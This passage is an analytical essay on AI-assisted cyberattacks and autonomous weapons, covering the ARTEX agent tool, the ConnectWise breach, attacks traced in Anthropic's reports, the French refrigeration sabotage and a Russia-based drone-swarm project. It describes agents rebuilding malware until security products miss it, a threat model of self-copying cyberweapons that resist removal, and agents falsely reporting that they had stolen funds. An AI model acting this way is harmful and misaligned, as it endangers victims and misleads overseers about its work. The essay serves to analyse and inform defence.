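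The FBI issued its own alert on 13 November. iAfrica (2026) quotes it as saying that ARTEX lets attackers "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours.

One of the alert's main examples is a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, which exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Nearly all were customers of Yegaram Savings Bank (40,000) or Shinhan Bank (25,000), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). The attacker entered one bank through a service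 brokers use to track loan applications, and another through a system for employees' mobile work. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding neglected systems like these.

It is doubtful that this attacker had only minimal expertise. CrowdStrike recovered a session in which the user had an AI tool write a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in China's Guangdong province. The details may be false (the user first entered a birth date that would make the person 19), and Korean police have not ruled out an organised group. But someone who can pass as a security researcher is probably not a beginner. The attacker did lack some criminal knowledge, and asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data, as The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports.

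The security company Check Point provides better evidence about low-skill use. It found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had left their databases open to the internet. One operator wanted certificates for signing iPhone apps, which criminals can resell. The operator used two installations to target ten businesses for about two weeks, and mostly asked questions such as "What's the progress?" The agents found and checked the certificates without further help. They collected more than 300, three of which passed every check. Check Point estimates that the AI model cost $700 to $1,500, which works out at $233 to $500 for each usable certificate.

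Another operator told the agents to steal cryptocurrency and, according to IT-Online, gave no further prompts after setting the goals. The agents worked through 292 objectives and exchanged 400,791 messages. They found serious flaws but stole nothing. Some took a server's "success" response to mean they had cashed out and reported that they had, but the attacker's wallet held $0.

It is hard to tell how many people use ARTEX this way. The FBI cites more than 1,600 consoles (the web pages from which operators control the program) that anyone could find on the internet in early November. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) traces this figure to Check Point, which counted 1,608. The scanning company Censys counted 1,465, but found that about 650 of these sat in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves roughly 815 that look like separate installations. A Censys researcher acknowledges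 in UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online* that some belong to legitimate testers. Only 155 of the 1,465 also ran other software that Censys classes as a threat. But scans miss careful operators, who keep their consoles off the public internet. The counts are good evidence that ARTEX spread quickly, but they don't reliably indicate how many attackers have it.

### How many ConnectWise customers were breached

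Published accounts of the October attack on ConnectWise differ widely on the number of victims. ConnectWise is an American company that sells software to IT support firms. Attackers stole a credential belonging to its cloud backup service, which needs broad access to customers' email and files to copy them. Each customer has a tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud, and the credential could open every tenant that had authorised the service. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state.

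The attackers targeted more than 2,250 customer tenants. Microsoft, the original source of the number, wrote that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to those tenants and that most of its targeting failed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). The FBI then said in its alert that the compromise "enabled access" to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), but it later referred to "attempted authentication", as Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) reports.

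The most useful count of breaches comes from Huntress, a security company that monitors Microsoft 365 tenants for its clients. By the evening of 16 October, it had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants. Three days later, it had found activity from the attacker's address at almost 1,000 tenants, with successful sign-ins at more than 300, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. The true number of breached tenants is probably higher because Huntress does not monitor every customer, but nobody has published a total. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) explains that ConnectWise can't supply one because it can't see into its customers' tenants.

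A successful sign-in does not prove that data was stolen either, and the number of customers who lost data is unknown. But in two tenants that Huntress examined closely, the backup application gave itself administrator rights and added new credentials, which would have let the attackers return.

It is uncertain how much of this was uplift from agents. Once attackers have a credential that works on thousands of systems, an ordinary script can try them all, and Huntress called the attackers' behaviour "fast, scripted, and notably indiscriminate". Stealing the credential was harder, but ConnectWise has not explained how the attackers did it, so it is unclear whether they used agents. The stronger evidence of uplift in this campaign is that Storm-0940 repeatedly gained privileged access to organisations' cloud systems within three hours of first targeting them.

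### Students, extortionists and a hacktivist

Three cases in Anthropic's September report involve actors with far fewer resources than a spy agency. The first is GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates in computing and communication engineering. The group used agents to search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. An agent took a product's software apart, identified a possible weakness, wrote an attack and tested it on a copy of the product in the group's own lab, then revised the attack until it worked. One such workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws with no fix available, in a month.

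The group targeted about 50 organisations. It broke into an education company and a retailer, and obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. This is uplift in depth, because finding new flaws at that rate would normally take a team of experienced researchers. But the students already had some experience. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

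ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, was already running large thefts before its suspected affiliates turned to Claude. The AI mainly helped them work faster and on a larger scale. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic notes that the operators often did not understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the AI.

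The third case is a single French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with a political cause, who attacked European parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and the attack worked on at least four targets. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including records of people's political opinions, combined them with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, and published a search service on the dark web that let anyone look up people affiliated with a particular political movement by name.

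One person built all of this with stolen access to Claude. The Korean gang stole far more than it could turn into money, but the hacktivist did not need a buyer. An actor who wants to expose, frighten or destroy has done most of the work once they break in.

### Who gains most

Anthropic concludes from cases like these that AI has made states and other attackers more equal in capability, and that they now differ more in intent than in sophistication. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) likewise argues that the skill needed to use or build offensive tools has dropped sharply. The opposing view is that states gain most, because they already have what agents can't supply: intelligence about whom to attack, staff to use what they steal, and territory where foreign police can't reach them.

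The two claims can both be true. If AI lets a weak actor do ten units of harm instead of one, and a strong actor 300 instead of 100, the strong actor goes from doing 100 times as much harm as the weak one to 30 times as much. But the strong actor has added 200 units of harm and the weak one only nine. These numbers are hypothetical, but the real pattern could be similar. According to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from 'unsophisticated threat actors'* (2024), FBI official Cynthia Kaiser made a similar point in June 2024, saying that AI could raise a beginner to intermediate level and make even the most sophisticated adversaries more efficient.

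The evidence on methods supports Anthropic's view. GTG-20006, which the company links to a Russian state espionage group, used agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products could not detect it. This is impressive, but it is much like the students' flaw-hunting loop in kind. The Russian group also targeted more than 20 organisations, fewer than the lone hacktivist did.

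The group chose its targets very differently, though. It stole the complete development software for a military drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, such as Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A hacktivist with the same agent could perhaps have stolen the same files, but would have had no army to give them to. Staff may matter less than they did, since the group also used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, but knowing which companies to target and having a wartime use for their data still matter a great deal.

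The risk of arrest also depends on where the attacker is. The Korean police caught all seven gang members within four months of opening their investigation. If the bank attacker is in Guangdong, the police need China's cooperation to make an arrest. ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which is a greater risk for an attacker whom the local police can arrest than for a government officer working from their own country.

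Skill also still matters. The Korean ringleader taught himself to hack from blogs and videos but had also worked as a professional security tester. In the DeepSeek case from July, Unit 42 could confirm damage only from the hacker's own manual work. Where investigators know something about an attacker's background, it usually includes some training or work in security. The FBI's phrase "minimal technical expertise" therefore describes what ARTEX permits better than it describes the people known to have done serious damage with it. AI has narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers much more in breaking into systems than in choosing targets, profiting from the results and avoiding prison.

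### Old techniques at a lower price

A sceptic can reply that very little of this is new. Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers use language models to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks. Anthropic agrees that the attacks in its September report are familiar and rely on things like stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing. The Hunan students and the hacktivist did find new flaws, but they were of well-known kinds.

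AI agents can provide uplift without using original methods, because uplift is about harm. A burglar who can try every door in a city is more dangerous than one who can try only a single street, even if both just turn the handle. Many organisations used to be protected because attacking them was not worth anyone's time.

In the certificate thefts, two weeks of work by the model cost $700 to $1,500 for ten businesses, or $70 to $150 per target. A criminal who values an hour at $20 would spend more than that on a single eight-hour day of manual work. If a target offers a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 ransom, the expected return is $100, so an attack loses money on average at $160 for a day's manual work but makes money at $70 for the model. Anthropic expects more attacks on such previously marginal targets. This calculation leaves out the operator's time, the servers and the risk of arrest.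 The average return can also be zero, as it was across the cryptocurrency thief's 292 objectives.

Many of the attacks linked to ARTEX succeeded because of weak or known passwords and accounts without two-factor authentication, according to UA.News. Organisations have known how to fix both problems for years, so the sceptic has a point about defence.

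## Cyberattacks on infrastructure and the balance between attack and defence

An attacker who breaks into an office network can steal files, but one who breaks into an industrial controller, a small computer that runs physical equipment, can spoil food, stop a water pump or start a fire. Weak passwords and missing updates are common on both kinds of system.

### Military AI cyber agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe an extreme version of this threat, the military AI cyber agent, which they define as a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. When they wrote in June 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, but they argued that most of the parts already existed.

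Dubber and Lazar worked through the kill chain, the defence company Lockheed Martin's seven-stage description of a cyberattack. An attacker researches the target, prepares malware, delivers it, uses a flaw to run it, installs lasting access, opens a hidden channel for commands and finally carries out the attack's purpose, such as stealing data or destroying systems. Dubber and Lazar found AI tools that could handle each of the first six stages more or less independently. The tools were weakest at the last stage because it requires good decisions in a messy, unfamiliar network. They thought the remaining work was mainly to connect the specialised tools to a planner that could direct them reliably.

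In their invented example, a state orders an agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission and learns from stolen documents that staff print the voter rolls a week before polling day. It therefore wipes the servers and backups the day before printing. The agent worked out that the printing date mattered without the operator mentioning it.

Dubber and Lazar think an autonomous cyberweapon could cause a catastrophe, meaning losses at least as great as those from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. An agent that copied itself across many networks might be impossible to remove completely, and unlike a battlefield robot that escapes control, it would not soon run out of fuel and ammunition. They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to cut off these supplies is a powerful form of coercion. A small state might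 also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills the leadership or cuts the country off. Competition would push governments to field such agents before testing them fully.

The argument therefore holds only if agents can carry an attack through to its destructive end, states are willing to use them against infrastructure, the damage is enormous, and copies of the agents survive attempts to remove them. The attack on French refrigeration systems in October 2026 is a good test of several of these premises because it was large, physical and, according to France, the work of a state.

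### The sabotage of French refrigeration systems

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites, mostly supermarkets. Contractors could check temperatures remotely through the controllers' web pages, which anyone on the internet could reach. Diario TI's *Francia culpa a Irán del sabotaje a la refrigeración de 700 supermercados* reports that the attackers started defrost cycles with no time limit, raised the defrost temperature and switched off the alerts from the temperature probes. A defrost cycle normally warms a freezer briefly to melt the ice inside it, but without a time limit it also heats the food.

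Some refrigeration units went above 50°C, according to TechRadar's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir piraté les congélateurs de 700 supermarchés* (2026). The government counted at least 15 fires and prosecutors about 20. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques* (2026) puts the food losses at several tens of millions of euros. The victims included large chains such as Carrefour and Leclerc, as well as butchers and a slaughterhouse. The attackers also targeted small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

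On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps also known as CyberAv3ngers, and said it would seek European sanctions. Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusation as "baseless and malicious", according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). French investigators cited traces of Farsi, internet addresses traced to devices in Iran, and a propaganda outlet tied to the unit that publicised the attack on 13 October. They also found that the attackers had used the same servers to scan Schneider Electric equipment with methods the unit had used since at least April. This overlap in servers and methods is better evidence than the Farsi text because it is harder to fake, whereas another group could plant Farsi text fairly easily. It still depends on France having identified the earlier scans correctly.

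A second wave in early November affected businesses in at least 11 European countries. Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) notes that the French report does not cover this wave, so France's evidence about October should not be applied to it. Attackers also hit a company that supplies refrigeration to the French national blood service. The service's employees acted quickly to save the blood, and the rise in temperature had no serious consequences.

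### AI's part in the attack

The published evidence shows how the attackers ruined the food, but not that they used AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 12 November that they had. "That was a Chinese model," he told an audience at the Heritage Foundation, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. In his reported remarks, he did not name the model or give any evidence, and he spoke of 150 grocery stores when France had counted about 700 sites. He may have seen intelligence that he could not publish.

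The security company Recorded Future has better evidence that the group has AI tools. In October it found a configuration for LiteLLM, a program for using several AI models through one interface, on servers that the group's operators probably used. The same infrastructure hosted chat applications for Persian speakers. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) adds that the company saw servers in the group's anonymising network communicate with infrastructure that hosts Anthropic's Claude, but has not confirmed any specific misuse.

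Sabin (2026) reported in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* on 2 December that Recorded Future had just found more of the group's infrastructure, active and "primed for use", but had seen no new targets. The company has not independently linked any of these servers to the refrigeration attacks or determined whether AI played a role in them.

The scale of the October attack does not settle the matter. If the attackers had eight hours, they had to change the settings at one site every 41 seconds. That is too fast for one person, but easy for an ordinary script, since the sites used a few families of similar controllers. Since June 2024, the unit has also had scripts that can control Siemens and Rockwell equipment, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026).

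AI is more likely to have helped with the preparation. The industrial security company Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to recreate, in 28 minutes for about $6, six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment, one of the makes hit in France. Claroty had already done the research, so it knew what to ask for and could recognise a correct answer. Even so, the test suggests that an attacker no longer needs months to learn how an unfamiliar machine works. An Israeli specialist who responds to such attacks has also said that AI appeared to help Iranian hackers understand refrigeration systems quickly.

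Recorded Future (2026) judged in July that AI had very likely accelerated Iran's existing capabilities and had not created new ones. Claroty's Sean Tufts thinks the war between Iran and the United States explains more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI does. Both views fit the French case, in which a unit that already knew how to attack industrial equipment became willing to do so on a much larger scale.

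### How the threat model has fared

Dubber and Lazar were largely right about feasibility. Within about three months of their paper, GTG-1002 was using agents for most stages of an attack, and the Taiwan operation of July 2026 used free software to connect its agents. But both were spying operations, in which an agent that steals the wrong file can go back for another. To damage equipment, an agent has to understand the physical process that the equipment controls.

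Dubber and Lazar underrate this difficulty. They answer the objection that agents are too fragile to work unsupervised by pointing out that network traffic follows strict formats, so software can read it more easily than a robot can interpret a battlefield. They also note that the computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. But software can't learn from a message's format which setting will overheat a freezer. Claroty's experiment supports their conclusion better than their own reply does, because it concerns this kind of knowledge.

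There is strong evidence that states will attack infrastructure. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with other agencies, describes attacks on American water, energy and government sites, a few of which disrupted operations. According to TechRadar, the targets of attacks tied to Iran include more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota and a British power plant that went out of service for several days in August 2026. In December 2025, attackers wiped controllers and disabled protective relays at renewable energy substations in Poland. Polish investigators linked the attackers to a Russia-connected group, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland's energy infrastructure*.

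It is much less clear that states want to leave such attacks entirely to an agent. Cybersecurity Dive reports that there is no sign so far that Iran has developed fully autonomous models, and the dead hand is still a hypothesis.

The damage has also been far from catastrophic. France's losses were several hundred times smaller than those from the two worms, and the worms caused nothing like the loss of life in the tsunami. But the food supply can withstand disruption fairly well. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported on 4 December that CyberAv3ngers had moved from defacing the computers that staff use for monitoring to sabotaging those used for safety processes. The new campaign targets water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. Losing a safety system does not always cause an accident, but it removes a protection that limits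 the harm when something else fails.

Dubber and Lazar propose three groups of defences. The first is to stop the technology from spreading. They say governments should not leak such agents or give them to proxy groups, and researchers should think hard before publishing dangerous tools. This advice has come too late for ordinary hacking agents. Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running ARTEX on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

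They also want better detection, including software that spots unusual behaviour and decoy systems that lure an agent to where defenders can study it. Only about one in six ARTEX servers stayed up for the whole 30 days, so a blocklist of addresses updated by hand is out of date within days. Recorded Future suggests blocking suspicious connections automatically, as long as each block is narrow and easy to reverse.

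Their remaining proposal is to help infrastructure survive a break-in, through separated networks, manual controls and backups that don't depend on computers. The refrigeration attacks support this proposal best. The attackers in October could switch off the temperature alerts because the alerts were part of the system they had taken over. They could not have switched off a simple thermostat that cuts the power and isn't connected to the network. At the blood service, quick action by employees prevented serious harm.

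### Malware that agents rebuild

The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 also set out to weaken detection. Its methods and targets match those of the group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic found that whenever a security product flagged a version of the group's malware already in use, the group's AI agents automatically rebuilt it. Once a new version escaped detection, the agents put it on disposable servers for use against the next victims. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the agents' written instructions.

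Security companies have long relied on signatures, patterns that identify known malware. In the past, a new signature could make months of an attacker's programming useless. If agents can replace the malware with little effort, most of the work falls on the defenders, who have to find and analyse each new version.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose defenders take 10 days to detect a new version and the attacker then takes 20 days to rebuild it. The share of time in which the attacker has an undetected tool in use is

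detection time ÷ (detection time + rebuild time) = 10 ÷ (10 + 20) = 33 percent.

If agents cut the rebuild time to half a day, the share rises to 10 ÷ 10.5, or 95 percent. To bring it back to 33 percent, defenders would have to detect each version within six hours, 40 times as fast as before. If detection still took 10 days, they would face about 35 new versions a year, up from 12.

The example assumes that the attacker uses one version at a time, learns of its detection at once and stops work during the rebuild. It also assumes that detection always takes 10 days and that every defender blocks a version as soon as one of them detects it. Some of these assumptions exaggerate the change, because a well-funded group could always keep a spare tool ready and so may never have lost 20 days. Others understate the problem, because many customers are slow to receive new signatures, and some of GTG-20006's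 malware froze its victims' security updates to keep the signatures out.

The most important assumption is that changing a tool's code is enough to evade detection. Security software that looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a program copying every saved password from a browser, may still catch the rebuilt tool because the tool has to do the same thing as before. Anthropic therefore says that AI threatens defences that rely on fixed signatures alone, and that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".

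### What Google's figures show about zero-days

Security researchers call a flaw an n-day instead of a zero-day once the software maker has published details of it or an update for it. Anyone who has not installed the update remains exposed. Google's researchers studied both kinds of flaw from January 2025 to August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives their monthly averages, from which the n-day figures can be calculated by subtraction.

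| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | about 2.5 | about 7 |

N-days account for about 60 percent of the increase. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study updates and sample code and turn them into working attacks, which is what exploit_agent was built to do.

Zero-days have averaged 11 a month in 2026, which would come to 132 over a full year. Google counted 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026). However, 22 of the 2026 cases came in August. Without that month, the average is between nine and ten, only a little above the 2025 level, so it is too early to call this a lasting rise.

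Attackers have begun to find zero-days with AI. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with a model. The exploit let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Its code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of AI output. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google may have stopped them by finding the exploit and alerting the tool's maker.

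In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offers two explanations for the modest rise in zero-days. AI may not yet be good enough to find many important new flaws, or attackers may be finding them and keeping quiet. He thinks the second is less likely. But the first is hard to reconcile with early testing by defenders, in which Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of flaws. A third explanation is that makers of widely used software have had the strongest tools and have found many of the flaws first.

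### The defenders' case

Software makers can now search their own code for flaws on a much larger scale than they could a year ago. Google fixed 433 flaws in a July 2026 update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in an equivalent update in 2025. Its own staff had reported 401 of the 433. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) adds that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no rise by late July. This may differ from Google's count partly because the catalogue uses other criteria and the July figure came before the jump in August.

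Across the industry, the number of disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Automated numbering of flaws can inflate the total. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) gives the example of about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, among which Google saw no exploited zero-days.

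Defenders gain more when AI fixes flaws as well as finding them. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them automatically. A developer that runs such tools before releasing a product can remove a flaw before it reaches any customer, and attackers then have no security update to study for clues to the flaw.

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of software errors, whereas testing finds only those that occur in the cases someone tries. Engineers state a property that a program must have, such as never writing outside the memory assigned to it, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the property holds for every permitted input. Writing such proofs by hand is slow and expensive, so AI that can write them would make the method practical for far more software.

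However, a proof covers only the property that the engineers stated. The login flaw that Google found in May came from a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and a proof of memory safety would not have caught it. Such a proof would not have protected the French freezers either, because the attackers used ordinary settings that worked as intended. Verification also does not stop someone with a stolen password if the program is designed to let in anyone who has one.

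### Short-term and long-term advantage

Attackers probably have the advantage for now. A software company can write a fix in a day, but each customer then has to test and install it, and attackers can study the update to find the flaw. Attackers can therefore benefit even from flaws that defenders find. In 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within seven days.

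The average time attackers need to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future. If that time is counted from the release of the update that fixes the flaw, an organisation that installs updates after two days used to be protected a day before the average attack, and now updates a day after it. One that takes 30 days used to be exposed for 27 days and is now exposed for 29. Faster exploitation therefore matters most to fairly careful organisations, which used to update in time. For slow ones, which were already exposed, the main new problem is the falling cost of attacks.

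In the long run, defenders have the advantage in products that their makers still maintain. They have the source code, they can search it for flaws before attackers see the product, and some AI companies give them early access to strong models. A fix also lasts, so attackers who relied on that flaw must find another. Defenders could lose this advantage if companies use AI to write new software faster than they can secure it. AI tools are also a new target. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, though attackers have exploited only a handful.

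Infrastructure will be the last to benefit from better cyber defences. KJZZ reports that operators often can't shut down a pump or cooling system to update it, and that vendors' contracts may require them to keep equipment online for remote maintenance. Many of the machines are old, so better tools for writing new software will not protect them until operators replace them.

Much of the present danger does not depend on software flaws. IOActive (2026), a security consultancy, points out that the US advisory on Iranian attacks describes opportunistic targeting of exposed devices and no new flaw, so operators should take the devices off the public internet rather than wait for an update. US agencies now give the same advice for refrigeration controllers. A supermarket that follows it mostly loses some convenience, because a contractor may have to visit to read the temperature.

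## Weapons that choose targets, and AI as a weapons engineer

The attackers in France did their damage with freezers, which aren't designed as weapons. AI also has two more direct military roles. It can choose targets on board a weapon, or it can help people design weapons, buy parts for them and plan their use. An AI company can close a weapons designer's account, but it can't switch off a model already running on someone else's drone.

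### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, explains that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description of what to hit. The person who activated it therefore doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where it will strike.

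The definition depends on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target, which is one of the five decisions that the operator of an AI agent can keep or hand over. A weapon can do much by itself without being autonomous in this sense. A homing missile steers itself, but usually towards a ship or aircraft that a person picked before launch. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone watches its camera feed and picks the target during the flight.

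| System | Who picks the specific target | What the machine does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled drone | The pilot, during the flight | Keeps itself stable and obeys commands |
| Homing missile | Usually a person, before launch | Steers towards that target |
| Autonomous weapon | The software, after launch | Searches, selects and strikes |
| Decision-support software | A person, often from a list that the software has ranked | Gives advice but fires nothing |

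Some missiles fly to an area and then search for any target of a certain type, such as a working radar. These are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, though people often call them homing missiles.

The definition doesn't require AI. A ship's gun that fires at any object approaching above a certain speed needs only a radar and a rule. Image recognition allows target profiles to include things that radar can't easily tell apart, such as a particular kind of truck or a human being. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to be an agent either. The robots in Hinton's scenario would set their own sub-goals as well as choose whom to shoot, but the ship's gun doesn't set any.

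### When the use of an autonomous weapon is misuse

If malicious use of AI means use intended to cause harm that the law forbids, a state that fires an autonomous weapon has not necessarily misused it. For example, a navy breaks no rule when it lets a gun shoot down incoming missiles over empty sea. The ICRC wants states to adopt new binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and strictly limit all others. This suggests that existing law does not already ban such weapons outright.

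Existing law restricts how armies may use weapons that choose their own targets. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The ICRC holds that the law requires humans to make these assessments for the particular circumstances of an attack. It also stresses that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

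Suppose a commander sends a drone to search several square kilometres for an hour and attack anyone carrying a rifle. A soldier who is trying to surrender may still have a rifle, and a farmer may carry one to protect livestock from wolves. The law protects both, but both match the drone's target description. The commander also can't weigh the harm to bystanders, because nobody knows at launch where the drone will strike or who will be nearby. Confining the drone to a trench line for five minutes would make that harm much easier to assess, because the commander could then know roughly whom it might hit.

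Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers also kill the wrong people, often out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, and that a machine is not driven by any of these. The argument is serious if the software is accurate and the profile describes only lawful targets. It is fairly strong when the targets are tanks and missiles but weak when they are people, because whether a soldier may lawfully kill someone can depend on what that person is doing or trying to do, which a camera may not reveal.

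Misuse therefore depends mainly on how a state uses the weapon. But using a weapon that finds and attacks people over a wide area comes close to misuse in itself, because the user can hardly make the judgements the law requires. This is true even if the user doesn't want to kill civilians. The laws of war forbid attacks with weapons that the attacker can't direct at a specific military target, and someone who knowingly launches such an attack intends what the law forbids.

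### How autonomous today's drones are

In 2025, human pilots still flew most of the small attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, using a video feed to steer them into their targets. The weak point is the radio link, which the enemy can jam, often in the last seconds before impact.

Both armies have looked for ways round the jamming. One is to trail a thin fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which keeps the pilot in full control. Another is software that steers the drone on its final approach to a target the pilot has marked on the screen, even if the link fails. Such a drone resembles a homing missile because a person still picks the specific target. It would become an autonomous weapon if the software also searched for targets.

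The ICRC says that militaries are developing and deploying weapons that choose targets in the air, on land and at sea. "Deploying" covers defensive guns as well as attack drones, so the statement isn't evidence that drones now commonly choose human targets.

It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a person or the drone chose the target. A drone that follows a marked target and one that finds its own can use the same camera, computer and explosive, and may differ only in a software setting. Someone who examines the wreckage or watches a video of the strike may be unable to tell which kind was used.

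Hinton expected leaders to let robots make such choices because leaders would not want to micromanage them. Jamming gives commanders a more immediate reason, because a human can't approve a strike once the drone has lost contact with its pilot. The army then has to choose between a drone that decides for itself whether to strike and one that crashes. An army can also run short of trained pilots long before it runs short of cheap drones.

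### GTG-27005: a swarm that could choose people

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an attempt to build drones that would make the whole targeting decision themselves. A Russia-based team, which the company calls GTG-27005, began work in mid-May 2026 on a swarm of kamikaze drones, which destroy themselves when they attack. The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and test the software.

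Coordination software and a shared memory would let the drones work together and cope with faults. A small onboard language model would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. Other software would steer each drone to its target by camera and issue the command to detonate. Possible targets included a "person" class, and no human would have to approve a strike.

This plan fits the ICRC's definition. It also goes beyond a simple target profile, because the onboard model would choose between courses of action. It is the closest documented case to the robots in Hinton's scenario, though the plan gave the model few choices and none involved gaining power.

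The team tested the swarm in a computer simulation of the drones and their surroundings, and also used real hardware. It loaded low-level code onto development boards, which engineers use to try out chips, and prepared small single-board computers of the kind a drone might carry. It then connected the simulation to a network of devices that could exchange messages. In this kind of test, real electronics receive simulated sensor data and respond as they would in flight.

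Such tests can show whether the code runs on the chips and whether the devices communicate with each other, but not whether a camera will recognise a person through smoke or whether the swarm will stay coordinated under jamming. Anthropic reports no flight or strike, so the swarm was a partly tested design rather than a working weapon.

The team trained its image-recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine collected online. The team divided targets into "enemy" and "friendly" and added a list of Russian systems for the drones to spare. Anthropic mentions no civilian category in its account. Software with only those two categories would have to label a farmer as one or the other, and a list of Russian equipment would not protect the farmer. If the finished system had worked as described, using it in a populated area would have been a clear case of misuse. The team repeatedly used a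 point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as its demonstration target.

Anthropic believes the members were freelancers who did both civilian and military jobs, not a state body. They claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and other state-backed sources, which Anthropic could not verify. The group used eight of its nine known accounts only for ordinary freelance work. A small team like this could write drone software without AI, but probably not all of these parts in a few months. If so, AI gave the team uplift in speed and depth, though this is hard to measure without knowing how well the parts worked.

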